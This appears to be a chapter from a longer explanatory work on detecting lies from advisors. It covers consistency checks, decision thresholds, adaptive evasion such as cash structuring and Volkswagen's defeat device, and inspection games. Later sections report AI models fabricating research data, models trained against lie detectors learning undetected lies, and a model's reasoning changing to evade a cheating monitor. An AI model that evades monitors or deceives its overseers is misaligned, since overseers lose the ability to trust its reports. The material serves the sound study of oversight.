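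The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they succeeded on only 85.8% of groups on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, managed 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). So in about one group in seven, a leading model with no apparent reason to lie got something wrong that it was capable of getting right.

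That rate is probably too high for ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting pictures. Still, suppose honest models fail a consistency check 14% of the time and lying models fail it 30% of the time. A failure then roughly doubles the odds of a lie. If 1% of the cases are lies, about 98% of the failures come from honest models.

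Answers can also change for good reasons. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports only a handful of clear consistency failures on 22 questions, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Out-of-date answers were a recurring weakness, and several models described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An auditor who compares answers from different days therefore has to check that the rules didn't change in between, and one who compares two wordings has to check that both ask about the same part of the UK.

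Repeating a question helps separate random slips from systematic differences. An advisor that gives an odd answer once in 20 tries probably just slipped. If it gives one answer in all 20 tries when the user seems to be a customer, and a different answer in all 20 when the user seems to be an inspector, chance can't explain the difference. The advisor could still have an honest reason, such as assuming that an inspector means something more technical by the question.

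An auditor can also measure how much the advisor's answers vary on similar questions where it has nothing to gain by lying, and flag only differences larger than that. Those questions need the same format as the suspicious ones, because irrelevant details in a prompt can make a model much less consistent.

### Choosing a threshold

The strength of evidence an auditor needs depends on what happens after a flag. Let p be the probability that a report is a lie, given its test result, and suppose a missed lie costs £50,000. If an inquiry costs £1,000 and always finds the truth, it is worthwhile when

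p × 50,000 > 1,000

which means that p is above 2%.

Now suppose the auditor dismisses flagged advisors without an inquiry, and that wrongly dismissing an honest one costs £200,000. Dismissal is worthwhile only when

p × 50,000 > (1 − p) × 200,000

which means that p is above 80%. With the test at the start of this section, a flag meant a 14% chance of a lie. That is ample reason for an inquiry, but nowhere near enough for a dismissal.

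The National Research Council agreed that the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Rejecting a nuclear physicist by mistake, for example, probably does more harm than rejecting a baggage screener. But it advised against using a formula for polygraph screening, because it saw no scientific way to measure scientists' morale and the chance of catching a spy on the same scale. It wanted elected officials or their deputies to weigh the two, and researchers to estimate how many errors each policy would cause. It said that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation.

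An investigation can also show why a report failed a check. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, which re-examines a study of spine trials, argues that published figures can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but that only an investigation can determine whether the cause was fraud. The paper applies the same rule to trials that pass. The earlier study found no sign of systematic fraud and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine, but the paper argues that this assumption is unwise.

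### The case for screening everyone

Automatic screening recalculated the p-values in 50,000 papers for much less money than a team of people would have needed. Screening everyone also gives the auditor less discretion over whom to suspect, and that discretion was a weakness of Carlisle's audit at *Anaesthesia*.

The strongest argument is that errors do harm whether or not anybody lied. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite a study of 1,330 retracted trials and the 4,095 meta-analyses that included them. Meta-analyses pool the results of earlier trials, and the retracted trials changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of them and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Retraction came on average almost three years after publication, and only 5% of the affected reviews were later corrected. Checking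 trials before publication could prevent this harm.

Mo and colleagues want automatic tools to choose which studies people examine first, but never to make the final judgment. They warn that a false flag can delay sound evidence, waste reviewers' time and damage reputations, so they want screening systems to be transparent and have documented error rates.

Screening may also deter people from lying. The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably have this effect, even when they are inaccurate, because deterrence depends on what people believe about the test. It found surprisingly little research on the question. It also expected deterrence to work better when people are unsure where the threshold lies, and to weaken if they learn that nobody ever fails. An auditor who relies on deterrence therefore has a reason to keep quiet about how the test performs, but honest advisors need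 that information to defend themselves against a false alarm.

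## Advisors who know the tests

Auditors usually measure a test's detection rate on liars who have never heard of it. Liars who know the test can change their lies to pass it, which is called adaptive evasion. The measured rate may be far higher than the rate at which the test catches these liars. American banking and the car industry provide two well-documented cases.

### Deposits just under $10,000

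Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The threshold is public, so people who want to avoid a report can split their cash into smaller amounts. Congress made this a crime, called structuring, in 1986, even when the money was earned legally.

In 1988 a gambler, Waldemar Ratzlaf, brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay a debt. When the staff said they would have to report the payment, he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid reporting. Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge later that year.

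Banks now also have to report suspicious patterns, and repeated deposits just under the threshold are one of the best known. But such deposits are only weak evidence of wrongdoing. The Dehko family, who ran a Michigan grocery shop, kept their deposits small because their insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash. The tax authorities seized about $35,000 from their account in 2013 and later returned it. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the government had seized money, and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten.

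### Volkswagen on the road and in the laboratory

Before a company can sell a new car in the United States, the model has to pass a laboratory emissions test. The car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. This makes the test fair but also easy to recognise. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test and turned the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

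In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which paid for the study, had expected to show that American diesels were clean. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the state regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

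Like any violation, the mismatch did not prove that anybody had cheated. Cars often emit more on the road than in a laboratory, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. This was harder to believe because the BMW had faced similar conditions. Volkswagen recalled its cars in December 2014 to update the software, but the regulator retested them and still found high emissions on the road. Regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted cheating. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

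### When cheating stops paying

Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. Suppose a mechanic gains £100 each time he bills for brake pads he hasn't fitted. Let q be the probability that an auditor inspects the car, d the inspection's detection rate, and P the penalty, including repayment. Cheating stops paying when

q × d × P > 100

If inspections find 80% of missing pads and the penalty is £2,000, the left side is 1,600q. The auditor therefore has to inspect more than one in 16 jobs (6.25%).

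Honest mechanics sometimes fail inspections too, which makes honesty less rewarding. If f is the false positive rate, the condition becomes

q × (d − f) × P > 100

With a false positive rate of 5%, the auditor has to inspect only slightly more jobs, 6.7%. But if the mechanics learn what the inspector looks for and the detection rate drops to 10%, the left side is only 100q, which can't exceed 100 even if the auditor inspects every car. A much higher penalty would make cheating unprofitable again, but each inspection would penalize honest mechanics half as often as cheats.

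The auditor is also tempted to stop inspecting when nobody cheats, because inspections then waste money. But once inspections stop, cheating becomes profitable again. Ignoring false alarms, suppose that an inspection costs £20 and detects 80% of false bills, and that exposing a false bill is worth £500 to the auditor. Inspections are then worthwhile only if more than 5% of bills are false.

0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20

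In equilibrium, 5% of bills are false and the auditor inspects 6.25% of jobs. Doubling the penalty to £4,000 lets the auditor inspect half as often but doesn't change the share of false bills.

An auditor who can make a binding promise does better. If she announces that she will inspect 7% of jobs, and keeps to that rate even when every mechanic seems honest, mechanics never gain by cheating. She can publish the rate as long as nobody can predict which jobs she will inspect.

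Before 2013, regulators rarely measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road, so Volkswagen had little reason to expect road tests. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion, or about €3,000 a car. If the software saved €300 a car, even that penalty would have deterred only a company that thought its chance of getting caught was above 10%.

### Planning for the disguise

An auditor can also predict how liars will respond to a test. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains if a message gets through, but loses something with each change made to it. The designer works out which change would get each spam message past an ordinary filter with the smallest loss to the spammer. The improved filter then checks whether an innocent-looking message could be spam that somebody has changed in that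 way.

The same reasoning applies to cash. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 honest deposits and 10 criminal ones a month between $9,000 and $10,000. When the reporting rule takes effect, criminals who used to deposit larger sums make another 90 deposits in this range. The criminal share rises from 1% to 9%, though ten out of eleven deposits in the range are still honest. An auditor who relied on records from before the rule would miss the change, but could predict it by asking where the larger deposits would go.

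Dalvi and colleagues found that their spam filter could do much better than one trained in the usual way. But they assumed that each side knew a great deal about the other's methods and costs. They also mainly analysed one move by the spammer and one reply, whereas real spammers then change their messages again.

### What changed when journals adopted statcheck

Many people who learn about a test respond by correcting their mistakes. Several psychology journals now run statcheck, the program that recalculates p-values, on the papers they receive. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) compared two of these journals with two similar ones that did not use it, examining more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistical results from before and after the two journals adopted the program. Errors, including those that moved a result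 across the 0.05 threshold, fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck.

The journals chose whether to adopt the program, so something else about them may have contributed to the improvement. The larger problem is that statcheck was used both to encourage the improvement and to measure it. Authors can run the program before they submit a paper, as Nature's *‘Spell-Checker for Statistics’ Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature* points out, so they know what it will find.

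Ingmar Böschen, who wrote a rival program, thinks the result needs more scrutiny. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) argues that many results pass only because statcheck doesn't recognise them. In his earlier *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results*, statcheck picked up 648 of 1,120 results that people had collected by hand, or 58%. According to Nature, another study found that statcheck is right more than 95% of the time. Both figures can be correct, because statcheck can be accurate on the results it reads and still miss many others.

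Suppose a journal's papers contain 100 results that statcheck can read, 10 of them wrong. If authors correct eight, the error rate falls to 2%. If those eight errors instead go uncorrected but end up in a form that statcheck can't read, it finds two errors in 92 results, or 2.2%, which is almost the same rate.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) concluded in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* that errors were about as common in results outside the standard format as in those that statcheck could read. But the papers they studied dated from before journals used statcheck, when researchers had no reason to treat the two kinds of result differently. The results that statcheck can read may no longer be representative, and someone would have to check by hand the results it skips to find out.

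Even a real correction may not mean better research. An author who gets a warning might find the mistake in the analysis, or might just change the p-value to match the other figures, and either version will pass the check. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* notes that little is known about why these errors arise, and considers typing mistakes, poor training and misrepresentation as possible causes. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* suggests that simply knowing about the check may change how authors report their results.

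The study shows that reports had fewer statistical inconsistencies, at least where statcheck could read them. That helps readers, who rely on the printed numbers, but it isn't evidence that the experiments were better or that fewer people invented data.

### Research data invented by AI

Inventing numbers that pass a statistical test used to take some skill. Hartgerink warned psychologists about the tests and offered them extra pay if their invented data escaped detection, but they were often caught anyway. AI models can now produce a table of invented patient data in minutes.

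In November 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to create fake data for a trial of two kinds of cornea transplant. The data covered 300 people and favoured one operation, although a real trial had found similar results for both. *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester to examine the data. They found that many patients' names didn't match their sex, that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that patients' eyesight before the operation was unrelated to their eyesight afterwards.

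Later studies gave models more information, for an honest purpose. Researchers often can't share patients' records, so they want artificial ones for teaching or testing software. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o summary statistics for 6,166 surgical patients and asked for a dataset to match. Twelve of the 13 variables did not differ significantly from the real data. The exception was body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

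GPT-4o had calculated each patient's BMI from height and weight, and the average height and weight were right. But the average BMI was 23.60, compared with 23.32 for the real patients. Taller people tend to be heavier, which keeps the average BMI down. If heights and weights with the published averages and spreads were unrelated, the average BMI would be about 23.6, so the model had apparently generated the two columns separately.

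### Correlations in newer models' data

More recent models do produce related columns, but the relationships are often wrong. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models summary statistics for 1,000 Japanese patients with broken hips. They asked for plausible relationships between the variables but did not supply the real correlations. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the averages with a typical error of a thousandth of a standard deviation. The table shows some of the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

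| Measurements compared | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of therapy and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Independence at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Wait for therapy and wait for surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Anyone might find it odd that Claude's patients received no more therapy if they stayed longer, but the other mistakes are harder to spot without real data. Some relationships were too strong. A formula fitted to Claude's patients explained 63% of the variation in their independence at discharge, while the same kind of formula explained only 26% for real patients. When Momosaki and colleagues applied Claude's formula to the real patients, it did worse than predicting the average for everybody.

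Each model produced only one dataset, which is too little to rank the models. No one was trying to deceive an auditor, so the study doesn't show what a determined fabricator could achieve. But the results suggest that an auditor should look at relationships between columns rather than averages, and have genuine data for comparison.

Invented measurements can also obey a physical law too well. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compares voltage and current readings from a short-circuit experiment with data that a language model generated for the same set-up by writing a script. Separate instruments make small errors, so real readings never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the experiment and 0.00000000000000005 ohms in the generated data, about the size of a computer's rounding error. The generated numbers must have come from the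 formula rather than from two instruments.

Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for truly new experiments. One circuit is too little evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that an auditor who rewarded closer agreement with Ohm's law would have preferred the invented data.

### Detecting invented tables

Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, built a detector for papers whose results an AI model has made up. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers about language technology, with invented results, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers by people. The detector uses a small language model to measure how surprising a table's digits are relative to its headings and labels. Invented tables tended to have conventional headings but unusual numbers. They also had more repeated values and smoother progressions than real results.

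People found the difference hard to see. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables scored an AUC of 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUC was 0.987, but it did worse on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2.

| Author of the invented papers | AUC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 22% | 5% |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 papers are fabricated. The detector will flag about nine of them if GPT-4o wrote them, but only two if GPT-5.2 did. In both cases, it will also flag 53 honest papers. GPT-5.2 had no instructions to avoid detection, but it wrote differently from the model used to train the detector, and there are already newer models than GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues, who trained the detector, recommend using it only to choose papers for people to examine, not as evidence of misconduct.

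### Training a model against a lie detector

An AI developer can use a lie detector to decide which answers to reward in training. The model may become honest, or may learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which happens. They used 65,000 situations in which a model could lie about something it had just read. In one, an app's AI assistant reads that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief then asks it whether anything has gone wrong.

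The lie detector measured the internal activity of an AI model. When the detector flagged an answer, a careful grader reviewed it. Otherwise, a less careful grader, who preferred a convincing lie to the truth, judged it. Cundy and Gleave simulated these graders by scoring an undetected lie 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on the graders' preferences, either by having the model generate answers and learn which scored best or by using a fixed set of answers that the model didn't write.

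| Training method | Detection rate in training | Lies told after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Model tries its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed set of answers | 82% | 15% |

When the model tried its own answers, lying became much more common once the detection rate fell below about 70% to 75%. With fixed answers, lying increased more gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Pressure to stay close to an earlier, honest version of the model also reduced lying. At a detection rate of about 70%, stronger pressure reduced lying towards zero, while weak pressure led to about 90% undetected lies.

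The inspection game would not have predicted these results if the detection rate had stayed the same. A lie that the detector catches with probability d has an average score of

2 × (1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

A lie's expected score is below the score of 1 for telling the truth whenever the detection rate d is more than one third. At 57%, a lie should have scored only about 0.3. But the 57% applied to lies in the original data, and a model that tries many answers can learn to tell the lies that go undetected. If its own detection rate falls below one third, lying scores higher than telling the truth.

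Many of the lies the detector missed still scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. The experiments used one set of situations and fairly small models, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the results apply to much larger ones. They also describe an earlier experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat. The reasoning then changed so that it no longer alerted the monitor.

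*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) later got better results on a different problem. It trained a model to correct its own factual mistakes, using rewards based on a reading of internal activity. The trained model made 58% fewer false claims when it ran with a monitor that pointed out likely mistakes. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer mistakes initially. The rest came from correcting mistakes the monitor had flagged and from the effect of those corrections on what the model wrote next.

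During training, Prasad and colleagues took the readings from a frozen copy of the original model, so the new model couldn't improve its score by changing its own internal activity. This sensible precaution can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and the models they trained still learned to evade it. The incentives may matter more, since Prasad and colleagues were trying to reduce honest errors and nothing in their training rewarded a convincing falsehood over the truth.

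### Why auditors hold checks back

A check loses value when a developer uses it to select what an auditor will see. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are lies, and a check flags 90% of the lies and no honest answers. If the developer discards every flagged answer, 500 honest answers and 50 lies remain, so the share of lies falls from 50% to 9%. But if the auditor runs the same check, it will find none of the remaining lies. A second check that also catches 90% of lies, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would find about 45 of them.

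The second is a held-out check, which the advisor has neither seen nor been trained on. Training makes a held-out check more important, because a model can learn to produce more of whatever the first check misses. Something similar happened with ArbitrageForecaster, which nearly eliminated one kind of inconsistency while its forecasts became less accurate and less consistent overall. Cundy and Gleave recommend extra held-out monitoring for anyone who trains with a lie detector.

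A held-out check can turn into a training target without anybody intending it. Suppose every version of a model that a company trains is dishonest, and a held-out check has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. If the company keeps training new versions until one passes, the chance that a dishonest version gets through within 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

A company can fit its model to a check it never trained on if it uses the results to decide which version to keep. An auditor can reduce this risk by running a held-out check rarely and replacing it after a failure leads the company to change the model.

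Checks are harder to keep hidden from language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of public text. Huang and colleagues collected human-written papers only from the previous month, to make it less likely that the models had been trained on them. Anyone who publishes a description of a check has to assume that future models will be trained on that description.

### Secret checks and published checks

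Keeping a test secret makes it harder for honest advisors to defend themselves and stops outside experts from finding the test's mistakes. Böschen could show which results statcheck misreads only because the program is public. Secret tests also tend to become known over time, because every accusation gives the accused some idea of what the auditor noticed, and inspectors who know the tests change jobs. TAB-AUDIT's code is already public, so anyone can see which features it uses.

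Cryptographers face a similar choice, and they generally follow Auguste Kerckhoffs' 1883 rule that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An auditor can do much the same by publishing the method and keeping only the next random choice secret. Freivalds' test works just as well after publication, because the auditor tosses the coins only after the advisor has reported the answer. Random inspections of a mechanic's work also remain just as effective, if the inspector looks for the brake pads themselves.

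Europe changed its car emissions tests after the Volkswagen scandal. The old test required clean exhaust for about 20 minutes in a laboratory, and a manufacturer could achieve that much more cheaply with software than by building a car that ran cleanly in many conditions. Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads. The rules are published, but traffic, weather and routes vary, so a manufacturer that knows the rules still has to make a car that runs cleanly in many conditions.

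Publishing a check weakens it most when it relies on something liars happen to do, such as making deposits of $9,900 or inventing tables that are too tidy, because they can stop doing it and keep lying. The same check can therefore be safe to publish for one purpose but not for another. A journal that uses statcheck to find typing errors loses nothing when authors run it first, because they have to make their numbers agree to pass. But the check becomes much less useful to a fraud investigator, because someone who invented the numbers can make them agree too.
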